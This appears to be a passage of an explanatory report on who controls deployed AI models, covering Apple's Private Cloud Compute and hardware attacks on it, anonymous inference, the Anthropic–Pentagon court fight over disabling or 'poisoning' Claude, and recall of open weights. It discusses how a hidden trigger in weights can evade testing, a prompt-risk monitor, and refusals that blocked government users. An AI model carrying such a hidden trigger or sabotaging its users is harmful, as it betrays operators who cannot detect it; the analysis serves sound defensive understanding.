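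TEE.fail had defeated both TDX and Nvidia's protection eight months earlier. Apple says it does not rely on these technologies alone. It keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google Cloud machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation must also use security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with one stolen Intel key should be unable to pass off an impostor machine as genuine. The second vendor's signature would not by itself stop someone from reading data in a genuine server's memory. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests may have had less protection.

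*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the protected virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. Google's own service, Private AI Compute, has a similar aim and runs Gemini on Google's TPU chips. At launch it offered less transparency, because Google relied on an external auditor to validate the design and left further transparency and attestation for later. An auditor's report covers the system at the time of the audit, while a phone that checks each server before sending data can also catch later changes.

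PCC has also taken on more tasks. Apple expanded the contents page of its PCC security guide on 7 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. The requirements are the same, but ConductAtlas lists new topics, including an agent that holds conversations and uses tools over a persistent connection. The guide describes this agent as keeping "bounded cross-request state", meaning it remembers a limited amount between requests. A conversation needs some memory, but keeping it means that data can stay on a server longer than it would for a single summary.

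### When a stranger owns the machine

An attack that needs physical access is a much bigger problem in a marketplace or a swarm than in a data centre. The owner of a home server can open it at any time, with no guards or colleagues to notice. A $1,000 attack device is affordable for an owner who expects to see valuable documents and can reuse the device.

Lin and Zhang planned to delay the confidential tier of their marketplace until shielding hardware was ready. TEE.fail suggests that such hardware will not be enough if it does not protect against physical attacks, which an untrustworthy owner is best placed to make. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil TEE.Fail, a Low-Cost DDR5 Bus Attack*, the researchers also forged attestations on BuilderNet, a network connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

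A network could accept only machines in approved data centres, which would make physical attacks harder but exclude most volunteers. Apple's other precautions are also hard to copy; for example, a volunteer network cannot inspect every computer before its owner receives it.

TEEs can still help against weaker attackers. They stop an owner who is curious but unwilling to tamper with hardware, and they protect an honest owner's users from an intruder who breaks in over the internet. That is probably not enough protection for a client's contract.

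### Hiding who asked

Another approach lets the machine's owner read the prompt but hides who sent it. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) proposes funion, a system based on a mix network. A mix network passes each message through several computers that delay and reorder messages, so an observer cannot match those going in with those coming out.

In funion, the user never directly contacts the computer that runs the model. The user leaves the encrypted input at one storage service, then sends the computer a key for reading it and another for leaving the result at a second service. The computer fetches the input, runs the model and stores the result at the second service, where the user collects it. All these messages go through the mix network and look the same as the dummy messages that users send all the time.

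Each mixing computer holds a message for a random time *X*, chosen so that

P(*X* > *t* + *s* | *X* > *t*) = P(*X* > *s*)

However long a message has waited, it is therefore no more likely to leave in the next second than one that has just arrived, so an observer cannot use the order of arrival to guess which departing message is which. The system also rounds computing times into a few public categories, because an unusually long job could otherwise identify its sender.

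Liao leaves two problems to other methods: the computer that runs the model works on readable data, and it may return a wrong answer. Liao has only estimated the delay, so the system's speed in practice is unknown.

| Design | Who asked | What they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary central service | The operator usually knows | The operator can read it |
| PCC | Hidden from Apple by the relay | Hidden from Apple by the server's design |
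| TEE on a stranger's machine | Depends on the network | Hidden, unless the owner defeats the hardware |
| funion | Hidden by the mix network | The computer's owner can read it |

Anonymity works well for a question that thousands of people might ask, such as one about the symptoms of a disease, but it does little for the lawyer, whose contract names the client and may contain the firm's letterhead. PCC combines both kinds of protection, so if one fails, the other may still limit the harm.

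### Control and outages

PCC reduces what Apple can see, but Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, whether that software runs in Apple's buildings or Google's. For its own servers, Apple also designs the chips whose keys sign the attestations. On Google Cloud, users also depend on Intel, Nvidia and Google to protect their own signing keys. A flaw in one vendor's chip design could affect every server that uses it.

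Apple also owns the phone software that performs the checks meant to keep Apple honest, so the lawyer is relying on researchers to notice if an update weakens those checks.

Privacy protections add parts that can fail, and they do not prevent outages. A relay that is available 99.95% of the time and has no substitute would add more than four hours of outage a year. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among the relay operators, and a Cloudflare fault in November 2025 cut users off from ChatGPT and Claude. An error in the public log could be worse, because if it made valid servers look unapproved, phones everywhere would not send them anything.

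Zhou and colleagues found that a device aims to keep about 50 one-time tokens, which last about 12 hours. A short fault in the service that issues them might therefore go unnoticed. During a longer outage, the lawyer could still proofread a letter with the phone's own model, but could not get a summary of the contract.

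## Who can change or switch off a model

Apple decides which software can run on its phones, and OpenAI or Anthropic can replace or withdraw a model for everyone who uses it over the internet. A supplier's power is less obvious when the model runs on the customer's own systems. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the extent of that power in two federal courts, after Pentagon officials claimed that the company could alter or disable Claude during a military operation.

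### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and launches the strike.

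In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

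On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so there were two court cases.

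### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

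Anthropic told the courts that it could not do what Michael feared, and denied having any "kill switch" in a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In California, it gave evidence that once it has handed over a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or see the Pentagon's prompts. It also said that a monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but that the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change Claude, it said, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

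The government offered no evidence against this, and its argument changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers then told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

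These are the powers at issue, and who holds them in three arrangements:

| Power | Claude through Anthropic's own service | Claude on Pentagon systems | Open-weights model on a firm's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the running copy | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | The firm |
| Replace the running copy | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | The firm |
| See the prompts | Anthropic, within its privacy rules | Not Anthropic | The firm |
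| Train the next version | Anthropic | Anthropic | The developer |
| Keep the old version | The customer, until Anthropic retires it | The Pentagon, as far as its contracts allow | The firm |

Installing the model on the customer's systems therefore takes away most of the supplier's control, even if the weights remain secret from the public. The supplier can still influence what the next version does and whether there is one.

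### Two laws, two rulings

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that it applies to covert acts, and that openly refusing a contract term is not one. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

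The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and the second designation was still in force. A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld that second designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive.

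The majority relied on Anthropic's control over Claude through training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

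The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. In the incident government lawyers repeatedly cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

Still, the majority was right that training is a form of control. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it works without any connection to the supplier. But it gives the supplier much less precise control than a kill switch. The supplier has to choose it before delivery, without knowing which operations the customer will run, and the customer can discover it in tests. The two contract terms that started the dispute gave Anthropic even less control, because it could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

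Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from surrounding words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

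The best argument for the Pentagon is that a military cannot plan properly around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written about the California decision. Anthropic's lawyer said in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That answer works for direct purchases but is less complete for products that other contractors have built with Claude. The majority accepted that a "clean break" was quicker than examining each of those uses, though Lin found that ordinary purchasing rules seemed to cover subcontractors too.

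The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

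### Whether tests would catch a poisoned version

Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why testing each new model would be insufficient. Whether testing is sufficient depends on how often the fault appears. A refusal that affects 1% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 random tests. If a hidden trigger affects one request in a million, testers need about three million tests for the same chance of seeing it. A saboteur could also choose a trigger that no tester would think to type, such as the name of a future operation.

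Testing therefore protects well against the broad restrictions that the majority described, but poorly against deliberate sabotage. The risk of sabotage isn't specific to Anthropic, though, because the Pentagon would have to trust any other company whose model replaced Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin concluded that the government's only remaining argument was its lack of trust in Anthropic.

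A customer can limit the damage by trying the new model on less important work first and keeping the old one ready.

### The government used the switch first

The government, not Anthropic, cut off federal agencies' access to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk.

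Open weights would not have helped a federal employee whose agency banned the model, because an agency can ban any software on its own computers. They could have helped private contractors. Hegseth's announcement, if enforced, would have made contractors choose between working for the military and doing business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. A contractor that had downloaded an open model would have had no business with the model's developer to end.

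A central operator also gives a government a single company to pressure. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, for example, he could have tried to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude. A government can also order the developer of an open model to change its next version, but the order would not affect the copies people already have.

### Windsurf loses Claude at short notice

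A commercial customer can lose a model much faster than the Pentagon did. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, offered several companies' models to its users, many of whom preferred Claude. On 3 June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

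The press reported at the time that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed at a TechCrunch conference that this was a reason. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would stay.

Windsurf still had some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough. It withdrew the affected models from free users, warned of temporary shortages, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The product kept working because it already supported other models, but people who had chosen it for Claude got a worse service or had to connect their own Anthropic accounts.

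OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. In July another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that it had full access to Claude again. Access depended on who was expected to own Windsurf, and no weights or servers had changed in those weeks.

Anthropic had ordinary business reasons, and few companies would want to supply a competitor when capacity is scarce. The short notice did more harm than the decision. Anthropic's own agreements with SpaceX require 90 days' notice from either side, so it was better protected against losing its computers than Windsurf was against losing Claude. A customer that depends on one model can ask for a similar clause, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get one.

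### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights remove the risk of such a cut-off because the user has a copy, but they also remove the developer's ability to correct a mistake. A central operator that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open model can delete the files from its website but not from other people's disks, and anyone who has a copy can publish it again.

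The developer can't force an update either, and many owners are slow to install even urgent security fixes for their serving software. Some people may also prefer the old version because of its flaw, such as agreeing to requests that the new one refuses.

When others run a model on their own servers, its developer also cannot watch for misuse, because it never receives their prompts. A central operator can look for suspicious patterns across millions of conversations and close an account. When an attacker took over an exposed Ollama server and used its model to run an attack tool, only the server's owner could have noticed. If the owner intends to misuse the model, nobody else is monitoring its use, and the owner can retrain it to weaken its refusals.

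A developer that keeps its weights secret can therefore publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. This is a good argument for waiting until tests have shown what a new model can do. It's a weaker argument for permanent secrecy, because one more open model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available.

If a thief copies the weights of a closed model, its operator can't change or switch off the stolen copy, just as the developer of an open model can't change or switch off copies that others have downloaded. Each additional place that holds the weights increases the risk of theft, so an operator that installs copies for customers to reassure them about control is more likely to lose control of the model. For example, if each place has a 1% chance of a theft in a year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft across five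 places is about 5%.

### Chinese open models in American companies

The difficulty of recalling open-weights models has become a political issue in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, both startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

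The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that it would take years to remove the models later. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

When a company uses the model through the developer's servers in China, the developer can read its requests and stop the service. Running a downloaded copy on the company's own servers prevents both, which leaves the company less exposed to the developer than a customer of Claude's ordinary online service is to Anthropic.

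The remaining risk is the one government lawyers raised about Claude, that the developer may have trained something harmful into the weights. Anyone can run as many tests on an open model as they can afford, which makes broad biases easier to find than in a closed one. But the weights are numbers, not readable instructions, so harmful behavior that appears only after a rare trigger is about as hard to find in an open model as in a closed one. A company can reduce the danger by limiting the model's access to things such as passwords, payment systems and the open internet.

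The warning about removal seems reasonable for companies that have customised a model and built products around it, because they would have to redo much of that work and test the results. But the same is true of closed models. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, although it had many reasons to hurry. A ban on Chinese models in federal work would rely on companies to report what they run, because no developer or government can find all the copies.

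### Cutting off a misuser and cutting off a customer

Anthropic's supporters and critics can both find evidence for their view in these cases. An operator can close a criminal's account or reduce its capacity, and it can do the same to a rival's future subsidiary. Only contracts, laws and competition limit how it uses this power.

The effect of a cut-off depends on what other models are available. If an open model with the same ability appears six months later, closing a misuser's account delays that person by six months at most. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the misuser would have attacked. Good alternatives also make a cut-off less harmful to an honest customer, as they did for Windsurf. Both the benefit and the harm are therefore greatest when one company's model is far ahead of all others.

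The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove two restrictions, and another government could press an operator to add some. Users of a central service in other countries might notice only that the answers had changed, and operators have made such changes without announcing them. A firm with its own copy would keep the model it had tested.

A model copy on a user's own server keeps its faults, such as outdated legal information, until somebody replaces it. If a law firm runs an open model this way, a supplier that dislikes one of the firm's new clients can't cut off its access, but the firm has to decide for itself when the model is too old to rely on.
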